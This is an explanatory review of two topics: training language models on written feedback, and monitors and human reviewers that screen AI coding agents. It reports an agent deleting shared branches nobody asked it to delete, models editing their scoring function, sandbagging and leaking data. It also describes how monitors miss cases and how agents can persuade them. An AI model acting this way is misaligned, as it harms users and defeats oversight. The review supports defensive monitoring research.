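Less repetition didn't lead to more success. The instruction raised the success rate by 17 percentage points without clearly reducing repetition, and the model solved no more tasks with the methods that targeted repetition than with the standard transcript. This part of the study tested one very small model on 24 tasks, so its results are only suggestive.

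Within each model family, larger models had a weaker tendency to repeat themselves. Gumaan didn't test any model above 1.7 billion parameters, but the coding results for Sonnet and Gemini suggest that capable models can overcome this tendency. Qwen3 Coder Flash's repeated submissions are harder to interpret, because the model may have copied its old code or reached the same wrong answer again.

### Using a model with feedback to teach itself

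A successful retry doesn't help with the next task unless something from it is saved. An early solution was to train on the improved answers. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wrote comments on 100 summaries, had a model revise each summary, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the best revisions. As with the critiques in Constitutional AI, the comments were not in the final training examples.

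Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the feedback to score the original answer instead. Their method, SDPO, uses one model as both student and teacher. The student answers the question. The teacher, which has the feedback in its prompt, calculates the probability of each token in the student's answer without writing a new one. Training then moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.

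The advantage of a possible next token v at position t is

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where x is the question, f is the feedback and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the answer so far. Suppose a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." If the feedback lowers the probability of the plus sign from 0.8 to 0.2, the plus sign gets an advantage of about −1.4. If it raises the probability of a closing bracket from 0.1 to 0.7, the bracket gets about +1.9. The feedback names a requirement without giving a location, and the model's own predictions supply the location.

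A similar ratio lowered scores when CoCA used it to weight tokens, but SDPO worked well in Hübotter and colleagues' coding experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B on 131 competition problems, with feedback such as the error type, the line number and the input that caused the error. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO needed a quarter as many generated answers to match GRPO's final accuracy. The evaluation used the same problems with a larger set of tests, so these figures measure learning on the training problems.

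The researchers also varied what the teacher saw. The table shows the student's accuracy after a slightly shorter training run.

| Information in the teacher's prompt | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error output | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both sources | 48.3% |
| Both sources and the failed attempt | 44.5% |

A successful attempt was more useful than an error message, but the two complemented each other. In the standard SDPO prompt, the error message appears only when no attempt in the group has succeeded, a case that gives GRPO no learning signal.

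Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered accuracy. When the teacher wrote its own answers, 30% produced the same output as the failed attempt, compared with 10% when it hadn't seen that attempt. This resembles Gumaan's result, but in a model with 8 billion parameters.

Another control averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token got the same value, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, though by less than the full method, so the extra information helped even without localisation. But that information included successful attempts, so the gain can't all be due to knowing why an answer failed. On science and tool-use tasks with no written feedback, where SDPO used only successful attempts, it still scored 70.2% to GRPO's 66.6%.

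SDPO depends on a model that can make sense of feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. For the weakest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, combining the two methods' advantage estimates, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's and 10% on SDPO's, worked much better than SDPO alone.

SDPO can also replace a long transcript of retries on a single hard problem by updating the weights after each failed attempt and then starting again from the original prompt. On problems where the starting model had less than a 3% chance of success in 64 attempts, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as independent sampling or an ordinary conversation to reach the same chance of success.

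### How a better teacher can make the student worse

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that moving a student towards a teacher that earns more reward can backfire. For example, a question might have three possible answers, worth 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After a step with SDPO's basic loss | After a step towards the average |
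|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 50% | 14% | 14% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 60% | 1% | 48% | 54% |
| Bad | 0 | 30% | 49% | 38% | 32% |
| Expected reward | | 0.40 | 0.505 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The teacher is better on average but almost never gives the mediocre answer. SDPO's basic loss depends on the ratio between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for an answer, which is 60 to 1 for the mediocre one. The step therefore moves a lot of probability away from the mediocre answer, and more of it goes to the bad answer than to the excellent one. The student's expected reward falls even though the student has moved towards a better teacher. The proof also covers the Jensen–Shannon loss that Hübotter and colleagues recommend for stability.

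The last column mixes 90% of the student's probabilities with 10% of the teacher's. DistIL, the method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, has approximately this effect for a small step under ideal conditions. It minimises the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_v \pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log \pi_{\text{student}}(v)$$

at each position the student reaches, which rewards the student for giving high probability to the tokens the teacher favours. If the teacher's expected reward exceeds the student's by Δ, a small step of size η raises the student's reward by about ηΔ.

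A second problem is that SDPO compares the student and teacher one token at a time, without giving an earlier token credit or blame for what it led to. Suppose the museum assistant announces "two Roman marvels" in its introduction, and the teacher's predictions differ from the student's only when the second Roman object appears. SDPO's update would mainly affect the later passage. DistIL adds a term that passes the later disagreement back to earlier tokens. In a two-step problem that Agrawal and colleagues constructed, training with local credit alone reaches an expected reward of 1/3, and adding credit for later consequences raises it to 2/5.

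The guarantee depends on the teacher being better than the student. If a critique names the wrong fault and makes the teacher worse, Δ is negative, and the same formula predicts that the student will get worse too.

DistIL's measured gains over SDPO were moderate:

| Task, starting from Qwen3-8B | GRPO | SDPO | DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, average over four subjects | 71.1% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
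| Competition programming | 40.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% |
| AIME 2025, after training on very hard maths problems | 66.9% | 68.3% | 71.1% |

Only the programming test used messages about failures, and there the lead over SDPO was just 1.5 points. The feedback was a successful attempt in science and a correct solution in maths, so most of this evidence is about learning from better answers. The maths result does show that having something to read helps. The model never solved a training problem, so GRPO left its starting score unchanged.

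### Training a model to succeed before it gets feedback

A model that learns to use critiques may still make the same mistakes on its first attempt. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with critiques from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, then tested it without critiques.

They compared two ways to turn critiques into better first attempts. In self-distillation, the model answers, reads a critique and answers again. Training then makes the second answer more likely in response to the original prompt. Unlike SDPO, this method needs a new answer, and it weights that answer by

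$$A = R(\text{second answer}) - \text{mean } R(\text{first answers})$$

The advantage a second answer gets depends on the baseline. If a quarter of first answers and all second answers are correct, each second answer gets an advantage of 0.75 when compared with the average first answer, but zero when compared only with other second answers.

The other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues argue that this helps most when success is rare. If one answer in 100 is correct, it can take about 100 attempts to estimate a useful direction from rewards, whereas every failed attempt comes with a critique.

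The table shows results on first attempts. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and LitBench tests creative writing on a ten-point scale.

| Training | Knights and Knaves | MATH500 | LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 37.6% | 4.20 |
| GRPO, one attempt | 37.3% | 52.6% | 6.83 |
| GRPO, two attempts with a critique between them | 35.2% | 52.3% | 6.41 |
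| Self-distillation | 80.2% | 54.8% | 8.80 |
| Feedback modelling | 88.0% | 56.7% | 8.40 |

On these tasks, adding critiques to ordinary GRPO didn't improve first attempts. The model could use the critique on its second attempt without learning to avoid the mistake on its first. The two new methods produced huge gains on the logic puzzles and much smaller ones in maths.

The researchers also replaced each critique with a sentence telling the model whether its answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both the puzzles and MATH500. This is unusually direct evidence that the content of a failure signal can matter in training, because the learning method stayed the same and only the text changed. But it doesn't isolate the effect of naming a criterion, because a critique from a larger model can also correct the reasoning or suggest a fix. The smaller model may therefore be learning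 some of its critic's skills.

Because feedback modelling teaches the model to write critiques, the model can also criticise and revise its own answers after training, without an outside critic. In tests on the puzzles and MATH500, its accuracy improved for a few rounds and then levelled off.

### Changing the prompt instead of the weights

Written feedback can also persist in a prompt. In GEPA (2026), a language model writes diagnoses of failures and revises the prompt to prevent those failures, while the weights stay fixed. The paper's subtitle is "Reflective prompt evolution can outperform reinforcement learning".

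The comparison may depend on the task. Song and colleagues' baselines included Feedback Descent, a related method that also improves text instead of weights. It scored 8.25 on LitBench, well above GRPO's 6.83. On Knights and Knaves, it solved 5.5% of the puzzles, slightly fewer than the untrained model, while GRPO solved 37.3%. Better instructions may help a model use skills it already has, but they can't easily supply a reasoning skill it lacks. Feedback Descent works differently from GEPA, so its failure on the puzzles doesn't show that GEPA would fail too.

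A developer can read a prompt and remove a mistaken diagnosis from it, which is one practical advantage over a weight update. Until someone does, the mistake can affect every task that uses the prompt. Tayal and colleagues describe the same danger in agents that save written lessons from past failures, because a poor lesson can spread an error to later tasks.

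## Monitor alerts and the work of human reviewers

Retrying can't undo an agent's deletion of someone's files, so for some actions the failure signal has to arrive before the agent acts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an AI coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

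### What an alert can contain

A monitor could report that command in at least five ways, and many monitors combine several of them.

| Output | For the deleted branches | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.92 | Ranking alerts and setting a threshold |
| Policy category | Irreversible deletion | Choosing who reviews the alert |
| Severity | High | Deciding whether to block, and how soon to look |
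| Quoted passage | The delete command | Finding the place in a long transcript |
| Rationale | "The user asked for a clean-up but never mentioned branches on the server" | Checking the verdict |

Severity names no criterion and gives no location, but it often decides what happens next.

*Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that returns a risk score, a risk level and a rationale. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) explains how the four risk levels affect whether an action can go ahead. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them, high-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and critical actions are always blocked. If the reviewer mistakes a high-risk action for a critical one, it therefore blocks the action even if the user explicitly asked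 for it.

Other monitors report problems after an interaction ends. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) describes one that reviews the interactions of OpenAI's internal coding agents within 30 minutes of their end and assigns each problem a category and severity. It flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently. That is reassuring, but it provides little evidence about problems that both the employees and the monitor missed.

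### A cheap screen before a slower judgement

Written reasons take time and computing power to produce, and most actions don't need them. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces the user's approval of each action with a classifier, produces them only for some actions. Reading files and editing files within the project skip the classifier. For most other actions, the classifier model first gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is yes, the same model receives the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding.

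Anthropic measured both stages on real actions by its employees' agents, real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms (10,000 real actions) | Missed overeager actions (52) | Missed data leaks (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. A system like this can't recover anything that the first stage lets through. If the first stage catches a share d₁ of bad actions and the second upholds a share d₂ of those, the system detects

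$$d = d_1 \times d_2$$

which here is 0.934 × 0.889, or 83%.

The trade looks good when bad actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is bad, about 1% of the first stage's alerts are real, compared with 17% of the full system's. The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The reasoning also helps the developer see why the classifier missed a dangerous action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the project's history. A bare "allow" wouldn't have shown whether the classifier had interpreted the command correctly. Anthropic hasn't yet found a fix, because every change it tried to the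 instructions had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

A second stage of review can improve a verdict without necessarily adding a reason for it, for example when both stages are classifiers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block harmful conversations with a chatbot, used to check the user's input and the model's output separately. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, replacing them with one classifier that checks the output in the context of the input more than halved successful attacks by human testers but took 50% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced the computing needed by screening all traffic with lightweight classifiers and escalating only suspicious exchanges to a second stage of classifiers. The finished system uses a fortieth as much computing as the single classifier and refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

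OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models label content by reasoning from a written policy that the developer supplies with it, so changing a rule doesn't require retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them when the subject is nuanced, when developers have few labelled examples, or when an explainable label matters more than speed.

The gpt-oss-safeguard models have respectable accuracy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the larger model F1 scores of 82.9% on one moderation test and 79.3% on another, where F1 combines the share of alerts that are real with the share of bad content detected. The much larger gpt-5-thinking scored 79.8% and 81.0%. According to the same report, however, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and reasoning through a policy can be slow. OpenAI uses small classifiers internally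 to decide which content needs the slower check. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing in some launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for the company's internal traffic. It starts with activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals instead of its text. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow, and then a human responds. A person at the end of such a chain can receive much more than a score if the system passes along the earlier findings.

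### What a blocked agent is told

Claude Code and Codex both send the reason for a denial back to the agent that made the request, so the alert also serves as written feedback. Claude Code also tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, the system hands control to the user, or ends the process if no user is available.

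The Codex version, described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome indirectly, but to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. The turn ends after three consecutive denials or ten denials in the last 50 reviews. If the reviewer runs out of time, the agent receives a different message explaining that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. This distinction is sensible because an agent that mistook a timeout for a denial might abandon a harmless plan.

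A user can also approve one retry of the exact action the Codex reviewer refused. The reviewer takes the approval into account but may still refuse.

Most actions never reach a reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can work freely. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

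Across OpenAI's internal deployment, agents found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. Trębacz and colleagues credit the rationale given with the denial, which is plausible given how much Yen and colleagues' models gained from specific feedback. But Trębacz and colleagues don't compare denials that include a rationale with denials that don't. A capable agent may well know why someone would object to its command without being told, just as Sonnet 4.6 could often find a bug after learning only that its code had failed.

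The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also caught 99.3% of attempts to run code, steal secrets or upload data through instructions hidden in content the agent reads. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowered this rate to 90.2%, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious.

### The reviewer's arithmetic

Suppose a monitor reads a million transcripts, of which 0.1% contain misconduct. It flags 95% of those and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest.

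- The 1,000 bad transcripts produce 950 real alerts.
- The 999,000 good transcripts produce 9,990 false alarms.

Reviewers therefore receive 10,940 alerts, of which 8.7% are real. In general, if π is the share of bad transcripts, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Reviewing the alerts at 10 minutes each takes about 1,820 hours, which is roughly a year's work for one person, or nearly two hours for every real case found.

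Nearly all of this work comes from false alarms. Perfect detection would add only 50 alerts, while halving the false-alarm rate would save reviewers about 830 hours.

Ten minutes may also be optimistic. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a hacking incident involving a large group of agents. The agents left 1.2 million file fragments and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR had to give much of the reading to other AI models and spent about $400,000 on them. A quoted passage helps a reviewer more with a transcript of that length than with a two-page chat.

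Hall and Thompson then tested AI auditors on agent transcripts that people had already labelled. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. Every auditor flagged one easy case where OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work and written in its reasoning that every submission would now pass.

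Even with those detection rates, most alerts would be false at a realistic base rate. With 98% detection, 5% false alarms and one bad transcript in 1,000, reviewers would get about 51 false alarms for each real case. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives a much lower ratio for the study, 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At the same error rates, about 3% of transcripts would have to be bad to produce that ratio.

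Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors are unsuitable for catching nearly every case but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second half needs a qualification when misbehaviour is rare. If a is the share of transcripts that raise an alert, the estimate is

$$\pi = \frac{a - f}{d - f}$$

In the example, a is 1.094%, which gives the correct estimate of 0.1%. But if the developer believes the false-alarm rate f is 1.05% when it is actually 1%, the estimate falls to about 0.05%, half the true figure. Someone still has to review enough alerts to measure f accurately.

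### Sorting alerts by category

Now suppose the same 10,940 alerts arrive with a category. The split below is invented, but the totals match.

| Category | Alerts | Real | Share real | Hours to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent outside the company | 3,000 | 600 | 20% | 500 |
| Destructive commands | 2,940 | 300 | 10% | 490 |
| Skipped software tests | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 833 |

A team with 990 hours could review every alert in the first two categories and find 900 of the 950 real cases. If the alerts had no categories and the team picked the same number of alerts at random, it would find about 516. A good score could also provide some of this improvement by ranking the likelier cases first.

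A category has other uses that a score doesn't. It lets the developer send suspected data leaks to a security team and skipped tests to the engineers who own the code. It also supports separate thresholds. An alert is worth reviewing if

$$p \times L > c$$

where p is the chance that it is real, L the loss that a review would prevent and c the cost of the review. If a leak would take 100 hours to clean up, a ten-minute review is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.2%. If a skipped test would take two hours to put right, the break-even point is about 8%. A single threshold for both would waste time on tests or let leaks through.

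People abandon tools that interrupt them too often. OpenAI writes that engineers bypass a slow or noisy system, so it accepted somewhat fewer detected bugs from the code-review agent it trained in return for fewer false alarms. If alerts are sorted by category, a developer can accept that tradeoff for minor bugs but not for leaked passwords.

Dismissing alerts in batches saves the most time but carries the most risk. Suppose 4,000 of the alerts about skipped tests seem to come from one harmless script. A reviewer reads 100 of them, finds nothing wrong and dismisses the rest, which saves about 650 hours. The batch could still plausibly contain as many as 120 real cases. To be 95% sure that it contained fewer than five, the reviewer would have to read about 1,800 alerts without finding a real case. To dismiss the batch safely, the reviewer therefore needs to understand why the script sets off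 the monitor and check that each alert has that cause.

A rationale can help form such batches. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to detect what an AI did wrong from how users respond, and to diagnose the failure. Diagnoses can reveal a common cause that a fixed list of categories doesn't include.

All of this depends on the monitor assigning the right category. If it labels 60 of the 600 real leaks as skipped tests, the team that reviews only the first two queues finds 840 real cases instead of 900. The monitor's detection rate is still 95%, so the loss doesn't show up in the usual accuracy figures. A monitor that flagged cases without categorizing them couldn't make this error. A developer can limit the loss by sending doubtful cases to two queues and regularly reviewing a random sample from the queue that otherwise goes unread.

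Getting every category right is hard. Maginative reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model reached 46.3% accuracy on an OpenAI test with several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. The test counts an answer as correct only if the model gets every policy right, so these figures aren't comparable with the F1 scores above. They do suggest that developers should measure the accuracy of categories separately from the accuracy of alerts.

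### Experiments with human reviewers

The arithmetic optimistically assumes that a person who looks at a real case will recognise it. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding sessions in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

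The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode would have allowed, so adding a human check of this quality would have raised detection by about half a percentage point. The testers also got worse as they saw more prompts, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

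The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The experiment also doesn't give false-alarm rates for the testers or auto mode on the same prompts. Still, the gap is too large for these limitations to explain much of it.

Data from real sessions point the same way, though less conclusively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Nobody assigned users to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

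Users approve 97% of ordinary permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Perhaps they judge an intention stated in words more carefully than a line of code. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation.

Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in traffic that users had already approved. This is evidence that the reviewer seldom interrupts people unnecessarily, but because users can approve requests out of habit, it doesn't reliably show that the approved actions were safe.

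The testers received ordinary prompts, without a monitor's reasons. An earlier study, *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), comes closer to testing whether reasons help. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues gave professional content moderators social media posts with different kinds of explanation. Moderators often ignored generic explanations, which did not affect their speed. Structured explanations, which broke a violation down into its parts, reduced decision time by 7.4%.

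If that reduction carried over to the million transcripts, it would save about 135 of the 1,820 hours. Lowering the monitor's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.92% would save as much. The benefit could be greater for agents' transcripts, which take much longer to search than posts, but the moderation study did not measure this.

The other study concerns accuracy. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and invented fewer, so the people evidently rejected some of the model's false reasons. Current models would probably do better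 on their own than CriticGPT did.

### Whether a stated reason misleads the reviewer

A well-written reason might instead persuade a reviewer to accept an alert they would have investigated if it had come without one. Because so few alerts are real, even a small effect would produce many errors. If reasons led reviewers to accept just 5% more of the 9,990 false alarms, they would wrongly confirm about 500 additional cases, over half the number of real detections (950).

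In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people work on three sets of questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved people's results, but explaining the advice didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) found a different result using maze tasks. Across five studies with 731 participants, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the reward for a right answer. Explanations could reduce misplaced trust when they made the AI's answer easier to check. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

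The two findings are compatible, and they suggest that the safest alerts include specific evidence a reviewer can check. The alert "This action is high risk because it may violate the user's intent" gives a reviewer nothing to verify. If the alert instead shows the delete command beside the user's original request, the reviewer can compare them in seconds. But a reviewer who checks only the quoted passage may miss a later message in which the user agreed to the deletion.

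AI reviewers have a similar weakness. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the input to auto mode's classifier so that the agent can't "talk the classifier into making a bad call". It also removes tool results, mainly because they may contain hostile instructions. The classifier did worse on the test of overeager actions when its input included both. In the investigation that Hall and Thompson describe, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

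Here the agent under review, not a monitor, gives the persuasive account, so the account usually favors leniency. A drawback of the remedy is that auto mode's classifier, which doesn't see tool results, can't tell whether the agent looked up the job it wants to cancel or made up its name. OpenAI's reviewer does receive the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning.

Anthropic's method of planting a known case in ordinary work could be used to test directly how rationales affect reviewers. An experimenter could randomly assign reviewers to receive a bare flag, a category, or a category with a quotation and a rationale. False alerts with convincing reasons would be planted among the real ones. The experimenter would then compare how long reviewers spend on each alert, how many false alerts they accept and how many real ones they dismiss. Time alone would be misleading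 because a reviewer could work quickly by accepting every rationale.

### Whether the rationale matches the trigger

A rationale can describe a genuine violation without being the reason the monitor raised the alert. In a two-stage system, this is partly a result of the design. Auto mode's first stage outputs only yes or no, so the reason attached to a denial comes from the second stage and can explain, at best, why that stage upheld the flag. The first stage might have flagged the action because of the word "delete", while the second cites the lack of consent.

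A model's explanation also doesn't reliably describe its own decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues rearranged the multiple-choice examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models often followed the pattern and chose "(A)" when it was wrong, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested newer models by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it at rates that were often below 20%. Both papers tested question answering, so these rates may not apply to monitors, but they are a good reason to test monitors too.

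A developer can check by editing the transcript and running the monitor again. For the deleted branches, three edits would be informative:

1. Change the command so that it deletes only local branches.
2. Add a message in which the user explicitly approves deleting the branches on the server.
3. Change the name of the project.

If the alert really depends on a destructive action without consent, the first two edits should clear it and the third should make no difference. Over many alerts, the developer can compare the effect of neutralising the cited passage with the effect of neutralising a random passage of similar length. If s is the monitor's score for a transcript, the average difference is

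$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[s(\text{random passage neutralised}) - s(\text{cited passage neutralised})\big]$$

Suppose the monitor's original score is 0.92. If the score falls to 0.20 when the developer removes the cited passage and to 0.88 when the developer removes a random one, F is 0.88 − 0.20 = 0.68, and the cited passage clearly matters. If both edits give 0.88, F is zero and the monitor was probably reacting to something else. A transcript with two violations complicates the test, because the second can sustain the alert after the developer removes the first. The developer then has to check whether the monitor's new rationale refers to the remaining violation.

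Anthropic ran a coarser version of this test while designing auto mode. When the classifier saw only the agent's actions and none of the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The user's messages therefore influence its verdicts, as its rationales about consent suggest. This doesn't show that any particular rationale is accurate, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention testing individual rationales in their descriptions of the two products.

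Like a critique that cites the wrong criterion, an alert that misstates its trigger does less harm to a reviewer deciding a single case than to a developer trying to repair the monitor. If hundreds of false alarms cite missing consent but the word "delete" triggers them, rewriting the consent rule won't stop them.

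## Diagnosing failures and reporting incidents

Even when an alert correctly identifies the violation and the passage where it occurred, the developer may not know the cause. Suppose a company's support assistant sends one customer's home address to another customer with the same surname. The label "disclosed private data" identifies the violation but not its cause, which might be a search tool that returns the records of every customer with that surname, or training that rewarded complete answers and rarely penalised disclosure. The company can fix the search tool by changing a permission, but only the model's developer can fix the training.

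The table follows this invented failure from alert to remedy.

| Stage | Finding | What the company can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The monitor gives the message a risk score of 0.94 | Hold the message |
| Criterion | The message gives one customer's data to another | Inform the privacy team and look for similar cases |
| Step | The message is step 9, but the search at step 4 had already returned both records | Run the agent again from step 4 |
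| Component | The search tool can read every account | Change the tool |
| Remedy | The tool returns only the signed-in customer's record | Repeat the run to check that the leak has stopped |

Attributing a failure at one step to a particular component is a causal claim, which the company can test with repeated runs. Suppose the address leaks in 12 of 20 runs with the original search tool and in none of 20 with the restricted one. The broad permission was therefore necessary for this leak. But the 12 leaks show that the model often passes on private data when it has access to it, so it could do the same through another tool. A report that gave "faulty permission" as the only cause would be accurate about this leak but omit the training problem.

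### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Researchers have tried to automate the task of finding which agent and which step caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. For each failure, annotators recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step and an explanation in plain language.

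The researchers tried three ways of using a language model to recover those labels. The model read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. The highest accuracies were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for the step.

Improving one of the two scores doesn't necessarily improve the other. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent may act many times in a run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. Telling a developer that the search agent caused the failure narrows the problem to one component but may leave dozens of actions to read.

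It can also be unclear which step is decisive. *FALAT* (2026) defines a decisive error as one whose correction would recover the final outcome. In the address example, correcting either the search at step 4 or the message at step 9 would prevent the leak, so both qualify. Several papers choose the earliest such error, which here is the search, though the message may be easier to block. When a run contains two independent fatal mistakes, neither qualifies, because correcting one leaves the other.

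*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes step labels as costly and often ambiguous, because finding the decisive step can take expertise in the task's subject. Some of the low scores on Who&When may therefore reflect uncertain labels as well as weak methods.

Its successor, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem by using failures the researchers created themselves, so they know where each error is. As *ReCast* (2026) describes it, they took successful runs, inserted one controlled error into each, and kept only the runs whose outcome changed from success to failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, each labeled with the agent, the step and one of 18 types of error.

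Inserting errors makes the failures less realistic. Each run was on course to succeed until the researchers intervened, whereas a natural failure might come from a combination of a vague request, a poor plan and a tool that returned half the data. The dataset also contains only the types of error that the researchers thought to insert. Good performance on Pro shows that a method can find a planted mistake, but not that it can diagnose a failure with several contributing causes.

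The newer methods mostly give the language model some structure to work with, instead of a raw log:

- AgentRx, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains, has a model write constraints that a correct run should satisfy. It checks every step against every constraint and gives the results to a judge. This is close to applying a rubric at each step, so the judge receives both criteria and locations.
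- FALAT traces which steps depended on which earlier ones, then checks the steps around its first choice in case a nearby error is the decisive one.
- *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) scores each step with a reward and picks the step with the lowest score.
- ReCast uses successful runs for comparison, so that a step can stand out by departing from what successful agents do.

FALAT was more accurate on Who&When than two specialised methods and direct prompting, with three language models. Its advantage was clearest in step accuracy. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* nevertheless called step accuracy "miserable" in its account of the original benchmark, and the newer papers still treat the problem as unsolved.

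Some papers also give credit for near misses. *DeFA* (2026) reports exact accuracy and accuracy within one and three steps. These looser scores need a random-guess baseline. In a 50-step run, a random guess hits the exact step 2% of the time but lands within three steps of an error in the middle of the run 14% of the time.

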